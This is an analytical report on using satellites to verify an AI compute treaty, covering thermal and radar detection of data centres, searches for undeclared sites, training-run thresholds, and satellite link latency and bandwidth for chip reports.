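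Other thermal satellites offer wider coverage at lower resolution. Hydrosat (2026) plans to launch the first two of its Osiris satellites in 2027, with thermal pixels 25 metres across and, eventually, daily coverage. A site the size of Ajman would fill 160 of those pixels, enough to show one end of the campus warming up but not to pick out a chiller.

### Radar and radio

Radar satellites build images from the echoes of microwave pulses they send out, so they work at night and through cloud. The OECD reports that a company released a commercial radar image with 16-centimetre detail in 2023. The supply is also growing, and Wall (2026), in *SpaceX launches 4 Earth-observing radar satellites, and 1 mystery spacecraft, to orbit*, reported a launch on 4 December. At a data centre, radar could follow construction through a cloudy season or show new cooling equipment arriving, but it doesn't measure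 heat.

Satellite radar might detect the motion of a data centre's cooling fans. A blade moving towards or away from the radar shifts the frequency of the echo by up to 2v/λ, where v is the blade's speed and λ is the radar's wavelength. For a blade tip moving at 40 metres a second and a 3-centimetre wave, the shift is at most about 2.7 kilohertz. But fan housings would hide much of the motion, and there appears to be no published test of this at a data centre. Detecting the fans would also show only that the cooling was on, not how much heat it was removing.

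Radio-sensing satellites detect transmitters on the ground. An operator can work out where a signal came from by comparing its arrival times at several satellites. HawkEye 360, an American operator, put six more satellites into orbit in October 2026, according to Business News This Week's *SFL Missions Surpasses 100-Satellite Milestone* (2026). The OECD says that such satellites can pick up ships' radars and even handheld radios if the signal is strong enough.

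Satellites that detect radio signals can pick up little from a data centre, because its traffic travels through fibre and shielded copper. At frequencies above 960 megahertz, American rules limit stray emissions from commercial computing equipment to 300 microvolts per metre at a distance of 10 metres, which corresponds to about 0.3 microwatts of radiated power. If 100,000 servers all emitted at the limit, they would together radiate about 0.03 watts, and metal racks and walls would absorb much of that. A handheld radio emits around 5 watts. Radio sensing from orbit could detect guards' radios or a microwave link at a remote site, which might make the site more suspicious, but it is unlikely to reveal the computers' activity.

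### Why heat does not identify the work

Even if thermal satellites could measure a site's load perfectly, an analyst would still have to guess the type of chip. If the computing equipment drew exactly 100 megawatts for 30 days, the building could hold the equivalent of 72,000 to 116,000 H100s, based on the range of efficiencies in Epoch AI's figures for xAI's sites. At the H100's usual training speed, that equipment could perform between 7.5 × 10²⁵ and 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations over the 30 days.

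That is an estimate of what the site could have done. The chips might have been used to train one model or fifty, or to answer customers' questions, and the cooling system would have removed the same 100 megawatts of heat. Chips can also draw a lot of power while doing little useful work.

Patterns over time contain more information. Chips that train one model together tend to compute and exchange results in step, which can make a site's power draw swing within seconds. Power draw from serving users is more likely to rise and fall over a day. But the water and metal in a cooling system smooth out rapid swings in heat before they reach the roof, and an operator can remove the daily pattern by running other jobs in quiet hours.

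Scher and Thiergart expect it would be difficult to classify chips' work from measures such as power consumption when a state is trying to deceive the verifier. They think it could become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could learn which readings go with which kind of work. They are referring to measurements of the chips themselves, whereas a satellite could observe only the cooling equipment, and only occasionally.

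### What heat could contribute to different rules

Heat is most useful for checking a facility limit, especially one that requires a site to close. A hall full of chips can't do large amounts of computing without releasing heat, so repeated thermal images showing that its cooling equipment was cold would be good evidence that the hall was idle. The verifier would have to check that the heat was not leaving by another route, such as into a river. Releasing 100 megawatts of heat into a river flowing at 100 cubic metres a second would warm the water by only about a quarter of a degree.

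Small violations are harder to detect. A forbidden training run on a thousand H100s needs only one to two megawatts. Epoch AI's estimates imply that a single chiller at Colossus 2 supports about 1.7 megawatts, so a run of this size in a supposedly closed data centre might show up as one warm chiller in an image with 3.5-metre resolution. At a site legally drawing 100 megawatts, the same run would be undetectable from orbit because it would add only 1–2% to the load.

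Heat can therefore show that a site could have broken a training limit, but not that it did. A 100-megawatt site could pass the draft treaty's ceiling within hours, so almost any permitted activity there would look like a possible breach. Thermal images also wouldn't show whether several smaller sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, were working together on one training run.

Scher and Thiergart favour a physical restriction that would make the question easier to answer. Inspectors could let a group of, for example, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The group could still answer users' questions in text, but it could not efficiently join a larger training run. Checking the restriction requires inspecting cables and network equipment indoors.

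Capability rules limit what a model can do, however much computing went into it. On 30 November 2026, as The Next Web reported, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Their suggested yardstick was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words or word fragments in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th one when predicting it. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options.

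A tester needs the model's probabilities on an agreed text to calculate its perplexity. The tester can't infer perplexity from the site's heat, because a better training method can lower perplexity without using more electricity, and a company can copy a model trained elsewhere onto the site's computers. Scher and Thiergart warn that even a verifier with access to a model has to make sure it is the one the developer uses.

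## Could satellites find a data centre that has not been declared?

Satellites could probably find an undeclared data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, as long as nobody has tried to hide it. Smaller sites look too much like other buildings.

Searching a country is harder than watching a known site because the analyst has to rule out everything else in the country. At Ajman and Colossus, analysts knew where to look and what the building was for, so they only had to measure it. Analysts can't rely on public directories to find other sites. According to the Federation of American Scientists, no comprehensive public database of data centres exists, and the lists that companies and other groups compile vary in completeness and accuracy.

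### Wide images and sharp images

A camera has a limited number of detectors across its field of view, so a satellite that takes sharper pictures usually takes narrower ones. An imaging satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about 15 times a day and can photograph one daylit strip of ground on each circuit. If it always looks straight down, the time it needs to cover the whole equator is roughly:

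Days = 40,075 km ÷ (image width in km × 15)

A Landsat image is 185 km wide (Pabian, 2015, *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*). The width is 13.1 km for WorldView-3, one of the sharpest commercial satellites (German Federal Foreign Office, 2021, *Toward Nuclear Disarmament*).

| Satellite | Pixel size | Image width | Days for one satellite to cover the equator |
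|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 | 30 m | 185 km | 14 |
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | 290 km | 9 |
| PlanetScope (Planet Labs) | 3–4 m | About 32 km | 83 |
| WorldView-3 (Vantor) | 0.31 m | 13.1 km | 204 |

The formula is slightly optimistic. A single Landsat satellite really takes 16 days and a single Sentinel-2 takes 10, partly because neighbouring strips overlap.

Operators can shorten these times by launching more satellites. About 85 PlanetScope satellites would be enough for daily coverage, and the Federal Foreign Office noted in 2021 that constellations could already photograph the entire planet every day. Sharp coverage would still take ten satellites like WorldView-3 about three weeks, even if there were no clouds and no other customers.

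Short revisit times can make high-resolution satellites seem better at searching than they are. Vantor, which has added six WorldView Legion satellites to its fleet, advertises up to 15 chances a day to photograph some places. The satellites achieve this by tilting towards a chosen target, and they are not photographing the rest of the country while they do.

Clouds cover about 55% of the world's land at any moment. If each day's weather were independent, eight daily attempts would give a 99.2% chance of at least one clear view of a given building, which would leave about 8,000 unseen in a million. Clouds tend to linger, so the real number would probably be higher. Guizhou, one of China's main data centre regions, is also one of its cloudiest provinces. Cloud only delays the sighting of a finished building, but it could cause a verifier to miss the months before the roof goes on.

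Darkness is less of a problem than cloud because a satellite can photograph a building in daylight instead, although the far north gets little usable light in winter. Radar works through cloud and in the dark, but the sharpest images from ICEYE, a Finnish radar operator, are only 5 km wide, so they are better for checking a suspicious site than for finding one.

### What it costs to photograph China

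China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres. At $15 per square kilometre, the lowest price that the Federation of American Scientists reports, one set of commercial images of the whole country would cost $144 million, and a new set every month would cost about $1.7 billion a year. At $300 per square kilometre, a single set would cost $2.9 billion.

Most research groups couldn't afford these sums, but a major government could. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts the capital cost of one data centre in Inner Mongolia at $8.4 billion, about 58 times the price of the cheapest national survey. Governments with their own reconnaissance satellites have already paid for them and don't pay by the square kilometre. For these governments, the main drawback of a search is that it takes cameras and analysts away from other work.

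A team of analysts could manage to search satellite images of a large country by eye. If an analyst spent one minute on each square kilometre, a single pass over China would take 160,000 hours, or about 80 years of full-time work, so a team of 80 could finish in a year. They would then have to repeat the search to find anything built in the meantime, unless software picked out the changes.

A staged search is much cheaper. Analysts start with free images, rule out land without large buildings, and buy sharp images of the rest. If this ruled out 95% of China, sharp images of the remaining 480,000 square kilometres would cost $7.2 million at the same low price.

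Epoch AI also uses free satellite images first and then sharper ones, but it usually starts from a news report or a company announcement. In one case, its analysts searched a Mississippi county by hand. China is about 6,000 times the size of an average Mississippi county, and a government hiding a data centre would not disclose which part of the country it was in.

A site wrongly discarded early in a staged search is unlikely to be checked again. A 10-megawatt data centre can fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, which covers only about 20 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image. Free images should be good enough to find a campus like the one in Inner Mongolia, but they are a poor first filter for a 2,000-square-metre building.

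### The problem of false alarms

Suppose a country has a million large buildings, 200 of which are undeclared data centres. A detector catches 90% of the data centres and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings. It would find 180 of the 200 sites and raise 9,998 false alarms. The share of flagged buildings that are really data centres is:

Share = d × s ÷ (d × s + f × (N − s))

Here N is the number of buildings, s is the number of undeclared sites, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Only 1.8% of flags, or about one in 57, would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.02%.

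A second test would help a lot if its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's. With the same accuracy, it would reduce the list to 162 real sites and 100 false alarms. But the mistakes are likely to be related. A refrigerated warehouse with rows of chillers on its roof might fool a computer, a human analyst and a heat sensor. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking heat images for a more distinctive sign, since a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range throughout the day. Each extra test also misses some real sites, and in this example the total missed rises from 20 to 38.

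How much those 38 matter depends on what the verifier wants to establish. One confirmed undeclared site proves that a state has broken its promise to declare every site. Showing that the state has stayed under a limit on its total computing power is much harder, because the verifier has to find nearly all of its sites.

### What automatic detectors have achieved

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports one public test of an automatic data centre classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer released in 2025. The classifier caught every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

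The result is encouraging for large sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the false-alarm rate or the number of large sites in the test. A perfect score on ten sites would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true detection rate as low as 74%. Showing that the rate was at least 90% would take 29 sites without a miss. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that their 10-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

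Cooling equipment gives a physical reason to expect a change near 10 megawatts, because cooling towers and large water-cooled plants generally make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is therefore unusual, but it is hardly proof of a data centre. If a million small buildings followed the American pattern, 30,000 would have a cooling tower.

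A data centre of around 1 megawatt is more likely to use the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A 100-kilowatt data centre, enough to power about 100 H100s, can fit in a 12-metre shipping container with cooling units like those of an ordinary commercial building.

Computers have already searched satellite images of whole countries for other kinds of infrastructure. Researchers at Peking University and Alibaba used 7.56 terabytes of high-resolution images to map 319,972 solar sites and 91,609 wind turbines in China, according to Blockport's *China maps 319,972 solar sites and 91,609 turbines with AI*. An earlier worldwide search for solar sites, described in *Global Renewables Watch* (2025), processed 550 terabytes of images and took a million hours of processor time plus 20,000 hours on graphics chips. A large company or a government could easily afford that much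 computing.

These projects show that searching at this scale is practical, but not that it would work for data centres. Solar panels are recognisable from above, whereas the distinctive part of a data centre is indoors. Even fairly distinctive buildings can be confused with other structures. Earth Genome's *Finding 5 billion chickens with human-in-the-loop AI model tuning via Earth Index* describes a search for large livestock farms in which the first model kept flagging solar farms. Solar farms are also long and arranged in rows, and few had existed when other researchers collected the training images. The model also flagged isolated box stores and stretches of motorway. Earth Genome corrected the solar farm errors by adding solar farms to the training data as examples of what not to flag. A detector trained on American data centres would probably need similar corrections in China, where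 substations are often under cover.

### What satellites found and missed in nuclear searches

Nuclear inspectors have faced the problem of undeclared facilities for decades. Baker explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* that states declare their nuclear material and its location, inspectors check those declarations on site, and looking for secret facilities is a separate task. The IAEA has had its own satellite imagery unit since 2001. Pabian thinks commercial satellite images may be most important for raising the chance of detecting forbidden activity.

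A data centre lacks the kind of distinctive pattern that can reveal an undeclared site in satellite images. In July 2021, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York, a researcher using such images discovered a field of missile silos that China was building near Hami, in the west of the country, and had not announced. The silos were about 3 km apart in a regular grid across open desert, and few other projects have that layout.

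During the Cold War, American satellites found critical parts of the Soviet nuclear programme, according to a CIA journal article that Pabian quotes. But Soviet deception and a lack of reliable sources on the ground left "significant intelligence gaps".

A later failure was at a site analysts were already watching. In November 2010 North Korean officials at the Yongbyon nuclear complex showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a hall that they said contained 2,000 uranium centrifuges. Outside experts had studied satellite images of Yongbyon for years without publicly identifying the hall, because the images showed the building but not what was in it.

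Centrifuge halls are probably the closest nuclear equivalent of a data centre, as both are plain buildings full of identical machines. The Federal Foreign Office describes a study of whether air, water and soil samples collected across a wide area could reveal secret nuclear work, which ranked centrifuge plants as the hardest facilities to detect. The comparison fits a site with a thousand chips better than the largest data centres, which are easier to find because they need far more electricity and cooling than a small centrifuge plant.

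Analysts have also raised false alarms. Pabian lists a suspected centrifuge plant in Syria that was actually a cotton mill, and a round concrete foundation in Iran that looked like a reactor's but belonged to a hotel. A "mystery complex" in China turned out to be a group of ordinary factories. If a verifier under an AI treaty accused a state of hiding a data centre and inspectors found an ordinary factory, the verifier's next accusation would be easier to dismiss.

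### Narrowing the list with other records

Electricity records could help find an undeclared data centre, but only if they cover individual customers, because one site is too small to stand out in national totals. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts 30 gigawatts at about 2.5% of China's power generation capacity, so a 100-megawatt site would be less than 0.01%. A verifier would need the utility or the state to provide the customer records.

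Data centres tend to draw power steadily, day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. Electricity records and satellite images are still useful together because they tend to produce different false alarms. A paper mill, for example, stands out in electricity records but doesn't look much like a data centre in satellite images.

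Building permits can reveal new sites, and Wasil and colleagues suggest using customs data to track key components across borders. A verifier could also remove known sites from the list of suspects. Strider's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* counts more than 250 AI data centres in China's national network, and a treaty would presumably require China to declare most of them. Strider sells intelligence services and has an interest in making the problem look large, but a verifier could easily remove even twice that number from a list of 10,000 suspected sites.

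Chip sales records are probably the most useful kind because they limit how many chips there are to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a particular company, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that many of these can be traced too, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Those chips could also be spread across a hundred sites of 10,000 each, and a verifier who knows who bought a chip still may not know which building it is in.

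Suppose all these records together narrow the million buildings in the earlier example to 5,000, including 150 of the 200 undeclared sites. The same detector would now find 135 sites and raise only about 49 false alarms, so nearly three flags in four would be correct. But it would miss 65 sites, compared with 20 when it searched everywhere. A sensible verifier would search both lists, sending the short one to its best analysts first and working through the long one more slowly.

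Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if a treaty tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, the verifier would have to find hidden sites only when the treaty began, because no new chips could reach them afterwards. Satellites could then concentrate on buildings that already existed on that date, and years of archived images could show how they were built.

### How large must a site be before missing it matters?

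The answer depends on how much computing a treaty allows for a single training run. Four of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban runs above a fixed limit. The limit is 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, 10²⁵ in another proposal and 10²⁷ in the other two. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to reach each limit, assuming each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The last column follows Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment of sites that nobody has tried to hide.

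| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 289 days | 8 years | 790 years | No |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years | Unlikely |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years | Probably |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days | Yes |

Satellites look useful for enforcing a limit of 10²⁷ operations, because any single site that could break it within a year or two would be large enough to find, unless somebody had hidden it well. If the limit were 10²⁴, a site of 1,000 chips could break it in a month, and satellites would probably miss a site that small. A treaty that strict would have to rely mainly on chip records and human sources.

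The table overstates how well satellites can find data centres, because it treats each site separately and doesn't account for concealment. Developers are learning to spread a training run over several sites. Small, dispersed and underground sites are harder to find, as are AI chips that share a building with ordinary computing. The Federation of American Scientists notes that small and medium-sized data centres may occupy existing buildings or city centres and lack the features that make the largest ones recognisable. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

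Researchers disagree about how much could stay hidden from all detection methods combined. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a dispersed training operation is "highly unlikely" to stay secret. MIRI has a stake in the answer because it is defending its own proposed treaty.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is less optimistic. It estimates that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before an agreement could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, according to a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the group's policies competently. Treaty designers can plan around this range, though it is based on judgement rather than measurement.

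Those percentages of today's 20.2 million chips would come to between 20,000 and 280,000. If the chips were all equivalent to H100s and worked together efficiently, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in between two and a half hours and a day and a half, and 10²⁷ in between about 100 days and four years. A hidden project with 280,000 chips might therefore exceed even the loosest of the four ceilings. The world's stock of chips is also growing, and better training methods are reducing the computing needed for a given ability, so governments will be under pressure to lower the ceilings towards amounts of computing that satellites can't find.

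## How much delay does a satellite link add, and how much data can it carry?

A satellite in low orbit can relay a message and bring back the reply in about 20 to 50 milliseconds, while a geostationary satellite takes more than 600. Few of the checks proposed for AI compute need a faster answer than that. Upload speed is more of a constraint. An ordinary satellite link can easily carry short signed reports from every chip in a large data centre, but would take days to send a copy of a large AI model.

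### The shortest possible delay

Light travels 299,792 km in a second, so it takes 1.8 ms to reach a satellite 550 km overhead and 119 ms to reach geostationary orbit. When a satellite relays an exchange between a verifier and a data centre, the signal makes that trip four times. The verifier's question goes up and down, and then the reply goes up and down. If h is the satellite's height and c is the speed of light:

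Shortest round trip = 4h ÷ c

That gives a minimum delay of 7.3 ms for the low satellite and 477 ms for the geostationary one. If the satellite sent the query itself, the signal would make the trip only twice, and the minimum would fall to 3.7 ms or 239 ms.

Low satellites are rarely straight overhead. The slant range, which is the straight-line distance d to a satellite at an angle ε above the horizon, is:

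d = √(R² sin² ε + 2Rh + h²) − R sin ε

R is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km. At 25 degrees above the horizon, the low satellite is about 1,120 km away, twice its height, and the shortest round trip rises to 15 ms. At the same angle, a geostationary satellite is only 9% farther away than one directly overhead, and the round trip takes at least 521 ms.

No network can beat these figures. Real networks are slower because the equipment at each end takes time to process the signal, messages wait in queues, and most messages also cross part of the internet on the ground.

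### Coverage and handovers

Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *StarRTT*, recorded about 114 hours of traffic in Seoul over Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. They put the lowest angle at which a Starlink dish connects to a satellite at 25 degrees. Satellites nearer the horizon are farther away, and buildings and trees are more likely to block them. The minimum angle also determines how much ground one satellite can serve:

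θ = 90° − ε − arcsin(R cos ε ÷ (R + h))

Share of the Earth's surface = (1 − cos θ) ÷ 2

Here θ is the angle at the Earth's centre between the point directly below the satellite and the edge of the area it serves. For a height of 550 km and a minimum elevation of 25 degrees, θ is 8.5 degrees, so the satellite serves a circle about 940 km in radius, or 0.5% of the Earth's surface. On its 96-minute orbit, it stays more than 25 degrees above the horizon, as seen from any one place, for at most 2θ ÷ 360° × 96 minutes, which is 4.5 minutes. Many passes are shorter because the place crosses the circle near its edge.

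Dividing the Earth's surface by the area of one circle this size gives 184 satellites, but a real network needs more because the circles must overlap to avoid leaving gaps. Using satellites as low as 10 degrees above the horizon would triple the area each one serves, but the slant range would reach about 1,800 km and obstacles would interrupt the signal more often. One geostationary satellite is at least 25 degrees above the horizon across 23% of the Earth's surface.

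Starlink has far more satellites than the minimum. *Modeling and Analysis for Multiple-Layer LEO Satellite Internet of Things Constellations* (2026) calculates that a user on the equator has 38 of them in view on average. This lets Starlink choose which satellite serves each dish. Every 15 seconds, at fixed moments in each minute, it decides whether to move a dish to another satellite, which engineers call a handover. Lee and colleagues found that a connection to one satellite lasted 28.5 seconds on average, about a ninth of the time the satellite's position would allow, so most handovers are the operator's choice.

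For the simplest kind of relay, a satellite must have a line of sight to both the user's dish and a gateway, a ground station connected to the internet. Lee and colleagues infer that Starlink's gateways work only with satellites at least 35 degrees above the horizon. Under that rule, the dish and the gateway can be at most about 1,600 km apart. A data centre deep inside a large country that allowed no foreign gateways would need inter-satellite links.

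### Satellite paths against fibre

Light travels about a third more slowly through glass than through space, so a satellite route can be faster than a cable over a long distance. A signal takes 49 ms to cross 10,000 km of straight optical fibre. A satellite route between the same two points goes up 550 km, follows the Earth's curve between satellites by laser and comes back down. It is about 12,000 km long, but the signal takes only 40 ms.

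Over short distances the climb to orbit costs more than the faster travel saves. The satellite route becomes quicker when the distance along the ground is greater than:

D = 2h ÷ (n − 1 − h/R)

where n, about 1.47, is the factor by which glass slows light. For satellites at 550 km, D is about 2,900 km. That is close to the threshold of 3,000 km reported in *Temporary Laser Inter-Satellite Links in Free-Space Optical Satellite Networks* (2022).

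In *Optical Wireless Satellite Networks versus Optical Fiber Terrestrial Networks*, Chaudhry and Yanikomeroglu (2021) simulated an early Starlink design with laser links on three intercontinental routes. The satellites were faster than fibre on all three, and their advantage grew with distance. Real fibre links are also slower than the formula predicts because undersea cables take detours.

Signals sent by laser between satellites also take detours, because each satellite usually connects only to its neighbours, so the signal zigzags across a grid. *An experimental evaluation of satellite constellation emulators* (2026) compared programs that imitate satellite networks, using a 9,200 km route between Europe and California. Light in a vacuum could cover that distance and return in about 60 ms. Two of the programs gave round trips of 86 to 100 ms, and another gave 200 to 300 ms, though its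 route was very unstable. A perfectly straight fibre would take 90 ms, so satellites would probably be faster than a real cable on this route only because the cable isn't straight.

Verifiers would gain little from saving a few milliseconds between continents. That wouldn't affect a daily report, and location checks should use a device close to the chip.

### Measured delay

Starlink's delay is fairly close to the physical minimum on the part of the route it controls. *A First Look at Starlink Maritime on Cruise Ships* (Zhao, Malekinasab and Pan, 2026) reports measurements from one ship near the Bahamas in December 2025 and another in the Adriatic in July 2026. The median round trip between a ship's dish and the point where Starlink joins the public internet was 18 to 21 ms. The geometric minimum is 7 to 15 ms, depending on where the satellite is.

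Published averages for Starlink's delay differ by about a factor of two, mostly because the tests cover different routes. Starlink reported a median of 25.7 ms for its American customers at peak hours in June 2025, with fewer than 1% of measurements above 55 ms. Techlicious put the national median at around 50 ms. Speedify (2026) monitored 5,806 Starlink users in September and October 2026 and found 54 ms. Starlink times the trip from a customer's router to the internet and back. Independent tests usually continue to a server elsewhere, and they may include the customer's Wi-Fi.

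Local equipment can add more delay than the satellite does. On the cruise ships, Wi-Fi and the onboard network added 6 to 9 ms to the median round-trip time. On the larger ship, 5% of round trips from a passenger's cabin took more than 110 ms, although the satellite link had barely changed. A verifier would want to connect its equipment directly to the dish rather than through the data centre's network.

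Delay also varies by place. In Seoul, Lee and colleagues measured an average of about 35 ms when a satellite could reach a gateway in Japan directly, and more than 40 ms when the geometry suggested the signal had travelled between satellites by laser. They kept a large download running throughout, which probably raised both figures. Richter found delays of roughly 100 to 250 ms for encrypted connections from homes in various countries. An American median is therefore a poor guide to the delay a dish would have at a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

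Starlink's closest rivals are at an earlier stage. Amazon Leo had 396 satellites in orbit by mid-November 2026, according to *A Brief Overview of Non-Terrestrial Networks (Updated 2026)* (2026), and then lost the next 40 in a failed launch. ISPreview (2025) reported a delay of 47 to 48 ms in Amazon's own test. OneWeb's satellites fly higher than Starlink's, at about 1,200 km, where the shortest round trip is 16 ms. Even so, *Towards Reliable Connectivity* (2025) found that in suburbs OneWeb delivered messages within half a second slightly more often than Starlink did, possibly because OneWeb's dish was larger.

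| Network | Height | Shortest round trip, overhead | Shortest round trip, at 25° | Measured round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink | About 550 km | 7.3 ms | 15 ms | 18–21 ms to the edge of the internet, 50–54 ms in wider tests |
| Amazon Leo | Up to 630 km | 8.4 ms | 17 ms | 47–48 ms in the company's own test |
| HughesNet and Viasat | 35,786 km | 477 ms | 521 ms | Above 670 ms |

Techlicious reports that HughesNet and Viasat, two American services that use geostationary satellites, both had delays above 670 ms in early 2026. Better equipment could remove perhaps 150 to 200 ms of that, but the rest comes from the distance the signal has to travel.

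### Handovers, gaps and outages

A median delay doesn't show when the link slows down or stops. In *Statistical Characterization and Prediction of E2E Latency over LEO Satellite Networks*, Casparsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) sent 500 test messages a second through a Starlink dish in Denmark. Delays rose during about the first 140 ms and last 75 ms of each 15-second cycle, or 1.4% of the time. At the peak, messages leaving the dish took an average of 74 ms longer than usual. Because these disturbances follow a fixed timetable, a verifier could avoid them by sending its messages in the middle of a cycle.

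Short breaks are common too. Zhao and colleagues counted 364 in 132 hours on the ship in the Adriatic, and 44 in 84 hours near the Bahamas. Most lasted about a second or less. The Adriatic ship spent time moored beside a bridge in Dubrovnik, which probably blocked part of the sky. A dish on a data centre's roof should have a clear view, so the Bahamas rate of about one break every two hours is probably the better guide.

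*Robust Live Streaming over LEO Satellite Constellations* (2025) found that 87% of Starlink's interruptions lasted less than two seconds and 2.7% lasted more than five. The longest lasted 31 seconds. Interruptions were most frequent around eight in the evening, when many people were online.

Speedify reports much more total downtime, 3.2%, or about 46 minutes a day. The 364 breaks in the Adriatic would add up to less than 0.1% of the voyage if each lasted one second. Speedify's figure may include faults in people's homes and badly placed dishes, and the company benefits when any single connection looks unreliable, because it sells software that combines several. Speedify reports a low rate of data loss, 0.19%, but Richter found that the median loss could exceed 20% in some cases, so a verifier would have to test the link at each site.

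Sometimes the whole network fails. On 24 July 2025, a fault in Starlink's internal software cut off users worldwide for about two and a half hours, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Starlink network suffers rare global outage* (2025). Having thousands of satellites did not prevent this, because they all relied on the same software. In October 2026, *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine's Starlink outage, experts say* (Tucker, 2026) reported complaints from American allies about another outage, in Ukraine.

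A treaty could not sensibly treat one missed message as a violation. If chips had to report every minute, ordinary breaks in the link would cause false alarms, and a repeat of the July 2025 failure would make every satellite-connected data centre appear to break the rules at once. A daily report with several hours' grace would get through despite all of these interruptions, because the equipment could store the report and resend it.

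### How much data a link can carry

Consumer satellite services are built mainly for downloading, whereas a monitored data centre would mostly upload. Fierce Network's *Starlink broadband speeds increase in 2025, but they’re still not great* reports a median Starlink download speed of 133.8 megabits per second (Mbit/s) in the United States in late 2025. Uploads were much slower, with the median having reached 20 Mbit/s in 22 states by then, according to Techlicious. *A First Look at Starlink In-Flight Performance* (Ullah, Borgianni and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar median upload speed of 24 Mbit/s on aircraft. Geostationary services were far slower in early 2025, with upload speeds of 4.44 Mbit/s for HughesNet and 1.08 Mbit/s for Viasat, according to IEEE ComSoc's *GEO satellite internet from HughesNet and Viasat can’t compete with LEO Starlink* (2025).

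Whether those speeds are enough depends on what the verifier wants to see. A large AI model might have a trillion parameters, the numbers that it learns in training. If each takes up 2 bytes, a copy of the model is 2 terabytes (TB), or 16 trillion bits. The sending time is simply:

Time = number of bits ÷ bits per second

At 100 Mbit/s, the copy would take 44 hours. At 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), it would take less than three minutes.

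A report from a chip is tiny by comparison. About 300 bytes can hold the chip's identity, the time, a short summary of its activity and a digital signature that proves which chip sent it. Reports from 100,000 chips total 30 megabytes, which takes 2.4 seconds to send at 100 Mbit/s. All 20.2 million of the world's frontier AI chips could report over a single link of that speed in about eight minutes.

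| Link | Upload speed | Time to send a 2 TB model | Time to send 100,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viasat, US median | 1.08 Mbit/s | 171 days | 3.7 minutes |
| HughesNet, US median | 4.44 Mbit/s | 42 days | 54 seconds |
| Starlink, typical of the better US states | 20 Mbit/s | 9 days | 12 seconds |
| Round figure used above | 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | 2.4 seconds |
| Amazon Leo, advertised peak | 400 Mbit/s | 11 hours | 0.6 seconds |
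| Starlink's largest gateway service | 20 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 0.01 seconds |
| Optical fibre, one fast connection | 100 Gbit/s | 2.7 minutes | 0.002 seconds |

These times assume that the link runs continuously at full speed. Transfers would still be short with larger signatures. ML-DSA, an American standard for signatures designed to resist quantum computers, needs at least 2,420 bytes per signature. Sending 3,000-byte reports from 100,000 chips would take 24 seconds at 100 Mbit/s.

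The faster satellite services need more than a household dish. Zhao and colleagues describe a Starlink product that combines six or more dishes to upload at up to 600 Mbit/s. Starlink's gateway service offers up to 20 Gbit/s in each direction, but the customer needs at least four large dedicated antennas. Amazon advertises uploads of up to 400 Mbit/s for its best dish.

Users also share each satellite's capacity. Starlink says its third-generation satellites will each offer more than 200 Gbit/s of upload capacity, 24 times as much as the second generation. That implies about 8 Gbit/s for a second-generation satellite, enough for roughly 400 customers uploading at 20 Mbit/s at once. Developing Telecoms reported that the new satellites would start launching in late 2026. They should make large uploads more practical, but a data centre would still need a dish able to use the extra capacity.

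Links between satellites are faster than links to the ground. In Via Satellite's *Are Orbital Data Centers the Next Frontier of AI Infrastructure?* (2026), Brandon Karpf of the telecoms company NTT says the best laser links carry about 100 Gbit/s and could perhaps reach 400. The consultancy BCG puts today's radio links at 1 to 10 Gbit/s and says that lasers have exceeded 200 Gbit/s, but that the atmosphere can disrupt them. This affects lasers aimed at a data centre, which cloud can block, but not lasers between satellites.

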